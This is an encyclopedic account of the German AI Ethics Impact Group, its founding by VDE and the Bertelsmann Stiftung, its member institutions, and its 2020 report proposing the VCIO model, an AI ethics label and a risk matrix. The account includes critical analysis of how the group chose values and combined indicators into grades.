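# The AI Ethics Impact Group: its founding, members and work on the 2020 report

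## Why VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung formed the group

The AI Ethics Impact Group was a German consortium that worked from October 2019 to April 2020 on a way to measure whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system meets ethical requirements. Its leaders were VDE (the Association for Electrical, Electronic & Information Technologies) and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation based in Gütersloh. Six research institutions and think tanks joined them. On 2 April 2020 the group's 17 authors published their findings as *From Principles to Practice*.

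The 2020 report proposes three tools. The VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators, observables) uses four levels to break an abstract value such as transparency into things an assessor can check. The AI Ethics Label would show a separate grade from A to G for each of six values. The risk matrix sorts uses of AI into five classes by how much harm they could do and how much people depend on the decision.

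### The guideline problem

By the time the group published, well over a hundred sets of ethical guidelines for AI were in circulation. They included the April 2019 guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Union, a recommendation from the OECD, and the Beijing AI Principles. The number was rising quickly. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decision-making, began an inventory in April 2019 and had 83 entries at an interim count that year. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) put the inventory at more than 160 by the end of April 2020. The group's figure of well over a hundred therefore fits early 2020, when its authors were finishing, better than the previous autumn, when they started.

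The group observed that nearly all of the guidelines mention privacy, fairness or non-discrimination, transparency, safety and accountability. According to EngageMedia's *A critical view of AI ethics*, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found similar results in a study of 84 documents. Transparency, justice, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy came up most often, although no principle appeared in all 84.

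Few people would defend an algorithm that discriminates, but they may differ over what discrimination is, how to detect it, and what to do when preventing it conflicts with another value. A guideline that only calls for fairness leaves these questions open. The AI Ethics Impact Group argued that this vagueness caused practical problems. It said that companies did not know what the principles required of them and feared new red tape, that oversight bodies and watchdogs could not measure compliance, and that policymakers were unsure how to protect citizens without holding back innovation.

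Evidence from outside the group supported the complaint. CEPIS's *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI* reports that AlgorithmWatch found concrete proposals for enforcement in only ten of the 160-odd guidelines it examined. Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen who became one of the group's authors, reviewed 22 major guidelines and concluded that most often they have no impact on decisions in AI development. Both findings concern enforcement, which differs slightly from measurement, since a guideline could set up a complaints office without defining fairness. The group argued that measurement has to come first because an inspector cannot enforce a requirement that nobody knows how to check.

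### VDE and the work of a standards body

Standards bodies routinely turn general requirements into checkable ones. Their members, such as manufacturers, researchers, public authorities and consumer groups, agree by consensus on written technical rules that laws and contracts can then refer to. According to a VDE policy brief (2021), the European Commission gives a mandate to one of the European Union's three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), which work out the technical details with their national counterparts. Together they produce about 1,600 documents a year. The group called this a division of labour, in which experts settle the technical substance and legislation gives it "teeth" by referring to the standard. In AI ethics, a law might require at least a B for transparency, but only once somebody had defined the difference between a B and a C.

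VDE was well placed for such work. It had 36,000 members and combined science, standardisation and product testing. It was also the German member of three standards bodies: CENELEC for electrical engineering in Europe, ETSI for telecommunications, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

VDE's standards arm, DKE, began working on AI ethics before the group existed. From November 2018 to April 2020, DKE and DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, ran a project on ethics in standards for autonomous machines and vehicles, funded by the federal economics ministry. The resulting white paper, *Ethik und Künstliche Intelligenz*, drew on 77 experts. The project team collected requirements from existing ethics guidelines and kept only those that technical standards could address directly. This left ten attributes, including explainability, robustness and traceability.

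The white paper acknowledges the limits of the method. It does not set out to define ethical values, and it states that judging an AI's ethical behaviour first requires a social and political consensus. It refers some requirements, such as respect for the rule of law, back to the legislator. The project's make-up may also have mattered. Business and research each supplied about a third of the participants, while consumer protection made up 3 per cent, trade unions 1 per cent and other non-governmental organisations 11 per cent. A standards body that wanted to go further into ethics had reason to look for partners with a different following.

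On 16 October 2019, the same month the AI Ethics Impact Group began, DIN and DKE started work on a national roadmap for AI standards in front of more than 300 experts and stakeholders. DIN's *Artificial intelligence requires standards and specifications* (2019) lists "ethics / responsible AI" among the topics for its working groups. VDE thus had several related projects running at once, and the AI Ethics Impact Group was the one it shared with a foundation.

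### The Bertelsmann Stiftung and the Algo.Rules

The foundation came to the subject from social policy. Its Ethics of Algorithms project studied how algorithmic decision-making affects society, and aimed to make social benefit, rather than technical feasibility, guide the use of such systems. In 2019 the project published the Algo.Rules, nine principles for designing algorithmic systems, which it had developed with the Berlin think tank iRights.Lab.

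According to the project's website, *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*, a first workshop on the rules met in May 2018. Over that summer the organisers consulted 40 experts from politics, business, civil society and academia. A second workshop in the autumn covered implementation, and the public could contribute online at the end of the year. Almost 500 people eventually took part. The foundation's catalogue dates *Algo.Rules* (2019) to 7 March 2019, and the website also places the launch in March, so the April date the foundation gives elsewhere is probably a mistake.

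The rules ask the people responsible for a system to:

- understand how it works and what it may do
- assign responsibility for its effects to a person or legal entity
- document its goals and expected impact
- test its security
- tell people when they are dealing with an algorithm
- keep its decisions comprehensible
- keep it under human control
- review its effects regularly
- offer a way to complain

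These rules are more concrete than a list of values. They deal with procedure and deliberately leave moral norms aside, which in the project's view makes them usable across cultures. But they have no scale for measuring how well a system meets them. The rule on intelligibility, for instance, requires that people be able to understand how a system reaches its decisions, and that its operators publish information in plain terms. An auditor comparing two systems that both have some documentation could not use the rule to tell which does better, or whether either does well enough.

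The foundation knew that ethical principles were hard to implement. The Algo.Rules team had studied earlier catalogues and concluded that many had failed because their drafters neglected the practicalities or because their plans for implementation came to nothing. The foundation responded with a guidebook for developers, a paper on the role of executives and support for public authorities. The AI Ethics Impact Group was another attempt to solve the problem. In announcing the 2020 report, the Bertelsmann Stiftung conceded that, like many other initiatives, it still faced the challenge of putting its principles into practice.

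Neither convener seems to have published an account of what it wanted from the other, but their positions suggest a fairly good match. The foundation had a set of principles developed with broad participation and no way to make anyone follow them. VDE had seats in the bodies whose documents regulators cite, but its own field had just declined to settle questions of value. *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence*, an article from HLRS, the Stuttgart computing centre that took part in the group, says VDE's goal was to start developing a standardised evaluation system for AI applications. VDE also had an industrial interest. Its 2021 policy brief argues that German and European companies could compete internationally on ethically tested quality, though the brief appeared after the group had reported and may not reflect VDE's thinking in 2019.

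### The two people responsible

The 2020 report's imprint lists Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE and Carla Hustedt of the Bertelsmann Stiftung as the people responsible.

Hallensleben was Head of Digitalisation and AI at VDE and led the project. He also held two standardisation posts directly relevant to its subject. The first was in the AI Focus Group of CEN and CENELEC, which was preparing a report on what European AI standards should cover. According to the European Commission, the focus group was established in December 2018. Its report names Hallensleben as convenor, but *AI and Cybersecurity* (Bezombes, 2021) lists Bezombes as co-chair, so the two may have shared the leadership.

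Hallensleben also convened SEG 10, a systems evaluation group of the IEC. Such groups work at the earliest stage of standardisation, finding the relevant stakeholders and defining the problem. SEG 10 had to identify ethical and societal concerns about autonomous systems and AI, make recommendations to the IEC's management board, and write guidelines that other IEC committees could apply. In its call for participants, the American standards institute ANSI (2019) encouraged philosophers, social scientists and end users to join, although they are not typical members of an IEC committee.

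These posts gave the group unusually direct access to standardisation. The 2020 report recommends that European standards committees refine and complete the VCIO model, and its project leader was convening committees in the field. Interest from standards committees is therefore weaker evidence of outside approval than interest from a body with no such connection.

Hustedt led the Ethics of Algorithms project and had coordinated the development of the Algo.Rules. She had also advised the German parliament's commission of inquiry on AI about transparency. She and iRights.Lab both belonged to the group, so both organisations that had run the Algo.Rules process were represented. The AI Ethics Impact Group later described the findings of that process as essential for its framework.

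### Who began it, and when

*From principles to practice* (2020), a University of Tübingen news item, gives the most precise date. It reports that three members of the university's ethics centre had been working in the group since October 2019. The AI Ethics Impact Group writes on its website only that its members came together in 2019. If everyone started in October, they had about six months from first meeting to publication. The two conveners may have begun working together earlier.

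The participants give different accounts of who founded the group. The Bertelsmann Stiftung writes that it created the group in cooperation with VDE. HLRS, the computing centre at the University of Stuttgart, instead credits VDE with initiating and organising the group together with the foundation. According to a later article from the university, the two initiated it jointly.

Other accounts address the separate question of who led the group. The University of Tübingen says VDE led it in cooperation with the foundation, while VDE's policy brief and the group's website name the two as joint leaders. Together, the accounts suggest a joint initiative in which VDE ran the project from day to day, and Hallensleben's position as project leader supports this reading. They do not show who approached whom. The foundation is an interested party, and the Stuttgart centre, which has less at stake, may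 have known VDE only as the organiser.

Documents from the autumn of 2019 might settle the point, but web searches turn up no announcement of the group from before April 2020. Every available explanation of why the group formed therefore dates from after it had its results, and an outsider cannot tell whether its purpose changed during the work. Searches also turn up no statement of who paid for the work. The imprint lists no funder, whereas the white paper by DIN and DKE credits the economics ministry on its opening pages. The conveners may have covered the costs themselves, but no published source confirms this.

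### What the group wanted to achieve

The website lists four aims. The group wanted to support the enforcement of European values and the protection of citizens, and to make the quality of AI products visible and comparable in the market. It also wanted to spare companies unnecessary red tape, with requirements only where they were needed, and to make AI ethics easy to communicate and understand. In the closing chapter of the 2020 report, the group repeats these aims and says it has shown how to achieve them.

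The aims conflict to some extent. Protecting citizens requires thorough examination, which takes companies time and money. Comparing products requires a common standard, but hospitals and factories need different things from an AI system. Consumers want a quick answer, while developers need detailed instructions and regulators need something that will withstand scrutiny. The AI Ethics Impact Group acknowledged this last difficulty when it wrote that a framework must "simplify but not oversimplify".

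The 2020 report has three tools. The VCIO model provides the detail needed for enforcement, the label summarises the result for buyers and citizens, and the risk matrix is meant to limit the burden. The group expected most AI systems to fall into the matrix's lowest class, where no rating would be necessary.

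## What each member institution contributed

The 2020 report has 17 joint authors, listed alphabetically after Hallensleben and Hustedt, and no chapter has its own byline. The evidence for what each institution contributed therefore comes from the short biographies at the end of the report, the works the group cites and the members' own accounts.

| Institution | Authors | Stated field or role |
|---|---|---|
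| VDE | Sebastian Hallensleben, Andreas Hauschke | AI standardisation; explainability and testing of AI |
| Bertelsmann Stiftung | Carla Hustedt, Lajla Fetic | Social effects of algorithms; tools for the public sector |
| Technical University of Kaiserslautern, Algorithm Accountability Lab | Tobias Krafft, Marc Hauer | Risk matrix; accountability of algorithms |
| Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), Institute of Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) | Rafaela Hillerbrand, Paul Grünke, Torsten Fleischer | Technology assessment; philosophy of science |
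| University of Tübingen, International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW) | Jessica Heesen, Thilo Hagendorff, Wulf Loh | Ethics of media, technology and AI |
| University of Stuttgart, High-Performance Computing Center (HLRS) | Andreas Kaminski, Michael Herrmann | Philosophy of computer simulation and machine learning |
| iRights.Lab | Philipp Otto, Michael Puntschuh | Digital policy; applying the VCIO model to values |
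| Technical University of Darmstadt | Christoph Hubig | Practical philosophy; basis of the VCIO model |

Eight of the 17 members are philosophers or ethicists by job or training. The others come mainly from computer science, engineering and public policy. Some members combine fields. Hillerbrand, for example, holds doctorates in theoretical physics and philosophy, and Grünke and Herrmann have backgrounds in mathematics and philosophy.

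No AI company is among the authors, so firms did not help write the scale for grading their own products, but nobody represented the developers who would have to collect the evidence either. All eight institutions are German, although the AI Ethics Impact Group thinks its method could also work at European and international level.

### Hubig and the VCIO model

Hubig, an emeritus professor, was the only author from Darmstadt, but the group's central tool, the VCIO model, is based on his work. The group refers readers to his 2016 discussion paper *Indikatorenpolitik* ("indicator politics") for the model's foundation, but does not say how much of the model comes from that paper.

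The model has four levels:

- A value is a general ethical concern that should guide action, such as transparency.
- A criterion defines when a system fulfils or violates the value. One criterion for transparency is that the operator discloses where its data sets come from.
- An indicator is a sign that a system meets the criterion, which assessors usually cannot observe directly. The group phrases its indicators as questions, such as whether documentation exists of the data's origin.
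- An observable is one of the graded answers. For this question, the best answer is a comprehensive log of all training and operating data, with version control. Logging by an intermediary, such as a data supplier, ranks lower, and no logging at all ranks lowest.

A criterion typically needs several indicators, and one indicator can serve several criteria.

The group argues that experts cannot derive a checklist from a definition of transparency by logic alone, because each level leaves several options open at the level below, and choosing among them is itself a value judgement. A committee that wants to measure sustainability might choose resource depletion as a criterion, but the idea of sustainability does not require that choice. The committee must then pick indicators, partly according to what data are available. The people concerned therefore have to deliberate again at every level.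 Hubig calls this "indicator politics".

In his example, everyone accepts the water quality of a lake as a value. Residents who use the lake as a reservoir judge it by the quality of the drinking water, while people who fish there judge it by how well it supports the fish and their food chain. The phosphate level is an indicator for both criteria, but a low level suits drinking water better than it suits the fish. A chemist can measure the phosphate precisely, but someone has to decide which use of the lake matters more before anyone can say which level deserves the best grade.

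The same difficulty can arise with AI. One of the group's transparency indicators is who has access to information about the data sets and the model, and the best answer is "everyone". If that information revealed personal details, the same answer could count against the system on privacy.

Hubig's argument is persuasive, but it makes a rating scheme's grades easier to dispute. If no level follows from the one above, a grade depends on negotiated choices, and a critic can reject any of them without disputing the measurements. The group also calls indicators necessary conditions for fulfilling a criterion. This is hard to reconcile with its view that people set them through deliberation, unless an indicator becomes necessary only once a committee has adopted it. The group accepts that its choices are open to dispute and presents its tables for transparency, justice and accountability as suggestions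 for further negotiation.

The AI Ethics Impact Group also cites Hubig's 2007 book *Die Kunst des Möglichen* ("The Art of the Possible") on conflicts between values. The group suggests that regulators or users rank the competing values in one of two ways. They can start with the most urgent problem, meaning one that would make further action difficult if left unsolved, or they can appeal to higher-level values. These include option values, which concern how much room for action a decision leaves for the future, and legacy values, which concern people's ability to evaluate their own decisions and actions. For example, a hospital that had to give up some privacy to make a system more reliable would ask whether the trade closed off later choices and whether its staff could still judge the results. The group does not work through an AI case of this kind, so it is unclear whether two assessors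 would reach the same ranking.

Hubig also headed a commission that was revising the engineering profession's ethical principles to include AI. The commission was part of the VDI, an engineering association separate from VDE. His biography describes the group's procedure as consistent with the VDI's approach, which offers a model for comparing values without prescribing solutions.

### The risk matrix from Kaiserslautern

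The origin of the risk matrix is better documented. Krafft and Zweig proposed it in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019), a study for vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. Katharina Zweig headed the Algorithm Accountability Lab but is not one of the 2020 report's 17 authors. Krafft and Hauer represented the lab.

The study dealt with systems that learn from data to score or classify people. It argued that monitoring all of them equally would cost too much and hold back innovation, so it looked for a way to sort them by risk, which it said depends on the social setting as well as the software. Its example was airline seating. In a survey, 35 per cent of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra sat apart from their travelling companions, compared with 18 per cent of passengers in general. A Royal Aeronautical Society study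 later found that this could be dangerous as well as annoying, because separated families might move towards each other in an evacuation and slow it down.

The matrix's horizontal axis shows the intensity of potential harm. The AI Ethics Impact Group asks assessors to consider how a system affects fundamental rights, equality and social justice, how many people it affects, and how it affects society as a whole. The group considers harm to society separately because it can exceed the sum of the harm to individuals. As Krafft and Zweig point out, a filter that wrongly blocks a comment does little damage to one user, but error-prone filters across the internet could restrict public debate.

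The group warns against calculating this axis by multiplying damage by probability. That could give the same score to going out without an umbrella before a storm, which is likely to do minor damage, and a nuclear accident, which is unlikely but catastrophic. The group gives no alternative formula, so assessors would have to use their judgement.

The vertical axis shows how dependent people are on the decision, which the group breaks down into three factors:

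- Control is greater when a human acts between the system's output and its effect, as when a shopper decides whether to buy a recommended item.
- Switchability is the ability to change to another system or avoid the algorithmic decision altogether.
- Redress is the ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected in reasonable time.

One factor can partly make up for another. Krafft and Zweig give the example of tax assessment, which some German states had already automated. Taxpayers cannot choose a different tax office, but they can object and have a human official review the case.

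In the 2019 study, the axis measured the possibility of re-evaluating a wrong decision, either by going to another provider or by appealing. The group later renamed the axis and added human control as a factor, but still credits its charts to the 2019 study without mentioning the change. *AI Ethics*, a set of German slides by Hauer and Hustedt from June 2020, labels the same axis as the individual's freedom of action. The group also uses the word "vulnerability" for the horizontal axis in its charts and for the vertical axis in its text. The general idea remains clear, but assessors would need more precise definitions to place a system consistently.

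To show how much the setting matters, the group considers five uses of one recommendation algorithm: selecting clothing adverts, search results, job adverts and election adverts, and deciding access to medicines or therapies. The technical components could be the same in each case, but the purpose and training data differ. The table below gives the five classes. Krafft and Zweig classified the first four examples, and the AI Ethics Impact Group added the last.

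| Class | Example | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clothing adverts | No rating; a check afterwards if problems are suspected |
| 1 | Search results | An interface for outside testing and an explanation of the system's role in the decision |
| 2 | Job adverts | Disclosure of the input data and verifiable information about quality |
| 3 | Election adverts | Scrutiny of the data and learning method; only decisions that humans can understand |
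| 4 | Autonomous weapons | No AI permitted |

The requirements accumulate, so a system in class 3 must also meet those of classes 1 and 2. Job adverts are in class 2 because an algorithm might discriminate, for instance by showing some jobs only to young people. Election adverts are in class 3 because German broadcasting rules give parties equal access to airtime, and an algorithm could favour one party without anyone intending it. Neither publication's text explicitly assigns access to medicines to a class, but Krafft and Zweig suggest it may be better not to use learning systems at all for adverts promoting medical services.

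The class also depends on how much outsiders can find out about a system. More than 4,000 people donated their Google search results to a 2017 study by AlgorithmWatch and the Kaiserslautern lab, which found hardly any personalisation. Krafft and Zweig therefore put the search engine in class 1. They put Facebook's news feed in class 2, largely because a similar investigation was almost impossible. Where information is scarce, they assume the worst case, which gives companies a reason to open their systems to inspection.

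The group was stricter about class 4 than its source, Krafft and Zweig, who would allow an exception if a system's overall benefit provably outweighed the risk. The group calls on regulators to prohibit class 4 uses unless developers can reduce the harm or dependence enough to move the system into class 3.

Krafft and Zweig acknowledged that people with different viewpoints would place the same system differently in their proposed matrix. They rated China's planned citizen score as extremely risky, for example, but expected the Chinese government to see far less harm in it. They recommended workshops at which consumer advocates, companies, politicians and lawyers would classify examples together, and said the most urgent task was to test whether the matrix was useful. The group adopted the matrix little more than a year later and reports no such test. It did say that it had not set out to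 define fixed categories, and it left regulators to classify uses.

The 2019 study also contains an objection that applies to the AI Ethics Label. Krafft and Zweig rejected the idea of an "algorithm TÜV", named after Germany's technical inspection bodies, because they thought nobody could evaluate and approve a decision system apart from its social context. The label would grade a system independently of how people use it. The group addressed this by using the label to describe the system and the matrix to determine what a particular use requires. Only the two together show whether the system is acceptable.

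This works well for a property such as documentation, which stays the same wherever an organisation uses the system. Fairness depends more on context. Krafft and Zweig describe a speech test for Alzheimer's and other neurological diseases, which the Canadian company Winterlight Labs developed from recordings of native English speakers. When people less familiar with English paused to find words, the software wrongly classified their pauses as a symptom. A fairness grade based on the native speakers would have been misleading for this second group.

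### iRights.Lab and the step from rules to measurements

iRights.Lab contributed its experience with the Algo.Rules. Puntschuh had worked on them, and his biography credits him with contributing to the application of the VCIO model to values. This is one of the few places where the AI Ethics Impact Group links a named author to a specific part of the work. Otto, the think tank's founder and director, had published on digital policy and ethics, but his biography does not mention a particular contribution to the 2020 report.

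The group drew on the Algo.Rules particularly in its chapter on the VCIO model. It does not match individual rules to indicators, but some are closely similar. For example, the rule on responsibility resembles a question in the accountability table about whether the institutions involved have clarified their responsibilities. The four possible answers, ranked from highest to lowest, are a clearly defined contract, an agreement documented in another form, an oral agreement and no agreement. The Algo.Rules had no such scale, although the group does not explain why a contract should rank above other written agreements.

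### Tübingen, Karlsruhe and Stuttgart

The three remaining institutions supplied eight of the authors, but their individual contributions are harder to identify. Heesen led work on media ethics and information technology at Tübingen's ethics centre. She had directed several projects on developing AI in line with human values, and her biography says she contributed her findings to the 2020 report. Hagendorff was a technology ethicist in the university's machine learning research cluster, and his review of AI guidelines informed the choice of values. Loh worked on AI ethics and human-robot interaction, and was particularly interested in privacy, democratic participation and discrimination. The 2020 report also discusses privacy, but no source attributes that discussion to him.

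ITAS had advised lawmakers for many years by running the German parliament's technology assessment office, where it studied the consequences of new technologies. Hillerbrand had advised politicians and industry on using technology responsibly, and she later helped revise the VCIO model. Fleischer specialised in the effects of automation on transport, and Grünke was studying what people can learn from computer simulations and machine learning. In the group's tables, the best answer to whether an organisation has assessed trade-offs is that it uses a regular external technology impact assessment. ITAS may well have influenced this choice, but the group does not say so.

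HLRS took part through its department for the philosophy of science and technology, an unusual unit for a supercomputing centre. Kaminski, who headed the department, had been publishing since 2010 on how learning algorithms change the relationship between humans and machines. Herrmann was writing a doctorate on the connection between mathematics and technology in simulations and machine learning. HLRS calls the department a key member of the group. The clearest evidence of the department's work is in the report's section on reliability, which cites a 2019 handbook chapter Kaminski co-wrote on the trustworthiness of computer simulations. The citation shows that the group drew on his research, but not that he wrote the section.

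## How the group chose the design of its framework

### Rejecting built-in rules and company ethics boards

According to Andreas Kaminski of the Stuttgart computing centre, the AI Ethics Impact Group decided against having developers write ethical rules into algorithms and against having companies set up internal advisory boards. The group preferred what Kaminski called a third way, a common, measurable and enforceable framework for describing AI systems.

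Kaminski told HLRS that nobody could find built-in rules that would be acceptable in every country and every field. Hallensleben's summer school slides, *Operationalising Trust* (2023), give examples of such rules: a child matters more than an old person, or 100 severe injuries are better than one death. A carmaker that programmed either rule into a vehicle would be taking sides in a dispute that philosophers have not settled. The group's framework avoids this because it describes a system without deciding whether anyone should use it. Hallensleben says that what is acceptable is a political decision, which each jurisdiction makes differently.

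The framework still requires some agreement. Before assessors can grade privacy, someone has to decide which practices deserve an A, and the group regards such decisions as value judgements. But two countries that disagree about whether the police should use a system could agree on how to record where its training data came from.

Kaminski expected company boards to become a formality. The AI Ethics Impact Group gives fuller reasons when it compares what it calls the system and process perspectives. System requirements concern the product, such as whether experts can inspect the model for weaknesses. Process requirements concern how an organisation develops or uses the product, such as whether staff have reviewed the data for bias. The group considered system requirements easier to verify and compare, and process requirements better suited to cases where people disagree about a value or its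 meaning depends on context.

But it warned that relying on process alone would invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. Decisions that affect society would move into internal committees that outsiders often cannot observe. Hagendorff, a member of the group, had made a similar criticism in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), arguing that companies' voluntary commitments suggest to legislators that binding laws are unnecessary.

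The group therefore combined the two kinds of requirement. It also had a practical reason to do so, since the effects of an AI system depend on both its users and its builders. A developer can make a system explainable, but the organisation using it has to explain its decisions to the people affected.

The combination does not fully solve the fig-leaf problem. Most of the group's justice indicators concern whether someone has carried out a review, for example of the input data, the definition of the task or the design of the output. A company could carry out every review on schedule and still sell a system that discriminates. The group acknowledges in a footnote that checking for bias achieves nothing if nobody acts on the results, but few of the graded answers in its justice table require any action.

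Process requirements are also hard to reconcile with the label. The AI Ethics Impact Group says that assessors can grade a system before anyone uses it. In its example, software that estimates whether convicted criminals will reoffend would have the same rating in parole hearings as in planning support for released prisoners. Yet one accountability indicator covers whether the operating institution has assigned responsibilities, and another covers whether money is available for compensation. Two prison services could buy the same software and give different answers on these indicators. The group does not say whether each would need its own label.

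### Choosing six values

The group modelled the label on the European Union's energy label for household appliances, which buyers already understood. It suggested five to seven levels, enough to distinguish between products but few enough to read at a glance. An A would mean that a system fulfils a value completely or almost completely. Each value would have its own grade, so a hospital could put reliability first while a court concentrated on privacy and justice.

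The six values cover the following:

- **Transparency:** whether people can find out what data and model a system uses, and understand how it works and what it produces
- **Accountability:** whether identifiable people or institutions take responsibility for the system, including for compensation when nobody is clearly at fault
- **Privacy:** whether the operator uses personal data only for a specific purpose and with consent, and lets people correct or delete it
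- **Justice:** whether the system avoids discrimination, and whether someone has examined the working conditions behind it
- **Reliability:** whether the system performs as intended and withstands errors and attacks
- **Environmental sustainability:** how much energy and hardware the system consumes

The AI Ethics Impact Group explains only briefly how it selected its values. It wanted basic requirements for preventing harm and serving public welfare, and it chose them "building on a meta-analysis of relevant publications". The Bertelsmann Stiftung said the meta-analysis covered more than 100 AI ethics guidelines. The group also mentions operability, meaning how readily an organisation could put a value into practice.

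The available evidence suggests a much smaller number. Hallensleben's slides include a table headed as a meta-analysis of position papers, dated March 2020, with the six values listed beside it. The table has 21 columns, one for each guideline. Its main counts match those in the preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff 2019), which is evidently its source. The slide's figures were slightly out of date, because the version published on 1 February 2020 had added a report by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, bringing the total to 22 guidelines.

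| Category | Mentions in 2019 preprint (21 guidelines) | Mentions in 2020 article (22 guidelines) | Place on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy protection | 17 | 18 | Privacy |
| Fairness, non-discrimination, justice | 17 | 18 | Justice |
| Accountability | 17 | 17 | Accountability |
| Transparency, openness | 15 | 16 | Transparency |
| Safety, cybersecurity | 15 | 16 | Reliability |
| Common good, sustainability, well-being | 15 | 16 | Environmental sustainability |
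| Human oversight, control, auditing | 12 | 12 | No separate grade |
| Hidden costs, such as click work and energy | 1 | 2 | Partly under justice and sustainability |

The foundation may have confused the number of guidelines analysed with the number in circulation, which the group put at well over a hundred. Or it may have added several reviews together, since the group also cites an overview of 84 documents, which with Hagendorff's 22 would make 106 before removing duplicates. No published source settles the matter. The smaller count is still enough to explain the label, because its six most frequent categories correspond to the six values, and the next, human oversight, has noticeably fewer mentions.

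Frequency is a weak basis for choosing values, though. Hagendorff considered only guidelines in English and acknowledged a bias towards Western and northern countries. Some organisations also appear more than once. Three annual AI Now reports and two versions of a document from the engineering association IEEE fill five of the 21 columns.

Hagendorff also noticed that the values guidelines mention most often tend to be those for which engineers have developed, or could develop, technical solutions. By choosing values that were both popular and operable, the group may have favoured those that people in the field already knew how to measure.

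Environmental sustainability is the clearest exception. The matching category in the count also includes the common good and well-being, so a guideline could be counted there without discussing the environment. Energy and resources come under hidden costs, which only one of the 21 guidelines discussed, so the group must have had other reasons for giving the environment its own grade. It describes sustainability as an obligation to future generations and points out that the most powerful models had so far needed more computation and therefore more energy.

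Hidden costs also include click work, the repetitive labelling of training data by people. The AI Ethics Impact Group placed it under justice because specialised labelling companies, especially in Asia, often deny workers a minimum wage or other rights. Hagendorff had criticised guidelines for neglecting hidden social and ecological costs without good reason, and the group took up both points. However, its indicator for click work covers only whether someone has evaluated the working conditions, and the best answer requires an external evaluation but not decent pay.

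Human oversight has no grade of its own, although more than half of the guidelines covered it. The group does not explain the omission. It may have left oversight out because it depends on how an organisation uses a system, and because the risk matrix already covers whether a human acts between the system's output and its effect. The accountability table also has an indicator on the monitoring of systems that continue to learn. Even so, a buyer could not tell from the six grades whether a person can override the system.

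### Combining indicators into a grade

Each value has many indicators, and the group considered two methods of combining them: averaging and a minimum-requirements rule. Averaging lets a good score make up for a bad one, as when a B in one maths test and a D in another produce a C overall. The minimum-requirements rule works like ratings of water quality, where a bad phosphate level lowers the result however good the salt level is.

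The AI Ethics Impact Group recommended minimum requirements. It considered all the indicators equally important and necessary for an ethical system, and saw their effects as interrelated. For example, if a company checks for bias but does nothing about what it finds, the checking has no value, and a good mark for it should not raise the grade.

Suppose a system receives A, B, A and D on four transparency indicators (this example is not the group's). If an A counts as 7 points and a G as 1, the four grades are worth 7, 6, 7 and 4 points, and their average is 6, or a B. If the lowest grade decides the result instead, the system gets a D.

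The difference could determine whether an organisation may use the system. The group suggests, as an example, that regulators might require at least a B in every rating for risk class 2. The system would meet that requirement for transparency if its grades were averaged, but fail if the lowest grade decided the rating. If the D meant that the people affected could not understand the explanations they received, excellent records of the training data would not help them much.

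In the simplest form of the rule, the lowest grade becomes the overall grade. The group's version lets a committee set the minimum answer to each question for each overall grade. For instance, the committee could accept a C on a minor indicator for a B overall. But each exception would move it further from the view that all indicators are equally important.

Under a strict version of the rule, an additional question can lower a system's grade but never raise it, so a value that a committee examines more thoroughly will tend to receive worse grades. Because the group's tables contain 12 indicators for transparency, 14 for accountability and 18 for justice, a C for justice may not be comparable with a C for transparency.

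Some top grades may also be impossible to achieve. One justice indicator is whether someone has analysed the training data for bias. The best answer requires two conditions that usually conflict: demographic parity, which means a system approves the same share of each group, and equality of odds, which means it makes errors at the same rate in each group.

A hiring system that approves 80 per cent of qualified applicants and 20 per cent of unqualified ones in each of two groups satisfies equality of odds. If half of the first group is qualified, the system approves 50 per cent of that group. If a quarter of the second group is qualified, it approves 35 per cent, which violates demographic parity. The system can satisfy both conditions only if the groups have equal shares of qualified applicants, or if it approves qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless.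 If an A for justice required the best answer to every question, many well-designed systems could never get one.

The group also admitted that once a system has a B overall, its provider has little reason to improve any single indicator beyond the minimum, because the label would not show the improvement. The group suggested adding a plus sign to the grade when a certain number of indicators exceed the minimum, but it did not say how many.

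The group was also less strict about letting indicators offset one another than its recommendation implies. The main text says that they cannot, but two footnotes allow for "compensation" between them. The group does not reconcile these statements. A VDE-led specification of 2022 mixed averaging with minimum requirements.

### What the group left unfinished

The AI Ethics Impact Group drew up tables for only three of the six values. Privacy, reliability and environmental sustainability have written descriptions but no indicators or graded answers. The description of sustainability, for example, mentions efficient data centres, models that need less power and the disposal of old hardware, but gives no limit on how much electricity a system could use and still receive a B.

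The group described the three tables it had completed as work in progress, "neither comprehensive nor detailed enough for direct application". For example, one transparency indicator is whether developers have used the simplest and most intelligible model, taking accuracy and efficiency into account. According to a footnote, this indicator needs further specification because the simplest model may not be the most accurate.

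The tables rank the answers from best to worst but do not assign letters to them. Some questions have only two answers and others have four or more, so someone has to decide whether a plain "no" means a D or a G. The group describes two ways of doing this. A committee could start with the answers and give each one a letter, or start with the letters and define what each requires. Either way would need extensive negotiation with everyone involved, which the group did not begin.

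The group also did not settle who would award the grades. In a footnote, it offered an "initial hypothesis" that independent assessors should confirm grades A to D, while manufacturers could declare grades E to G themselves. This seems sensible, because a company has little to gain by falsely claiming an E. Every system subject to the sample requirement for class 2 would then need an outside assessment. The group did not estimate the cost of these assessments or say who would be qualified to do them.

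The 2020 report includes no rating of an actual AI system. A trial on even one product could have shown how long an assessment takes, whether companies can supply the evidence and whether two assessors reach the same grade.

### How the group worked

The AI Ethics Impact Group says it worked in a "science-based, interdisciplinary and participatory manner". The list of authors supports the claim that the work was interdisciplinary. The work was science-based in that it relied on members' published research, though the group did not test its own tools. The claim that the work was participatory is the hardest to verify.

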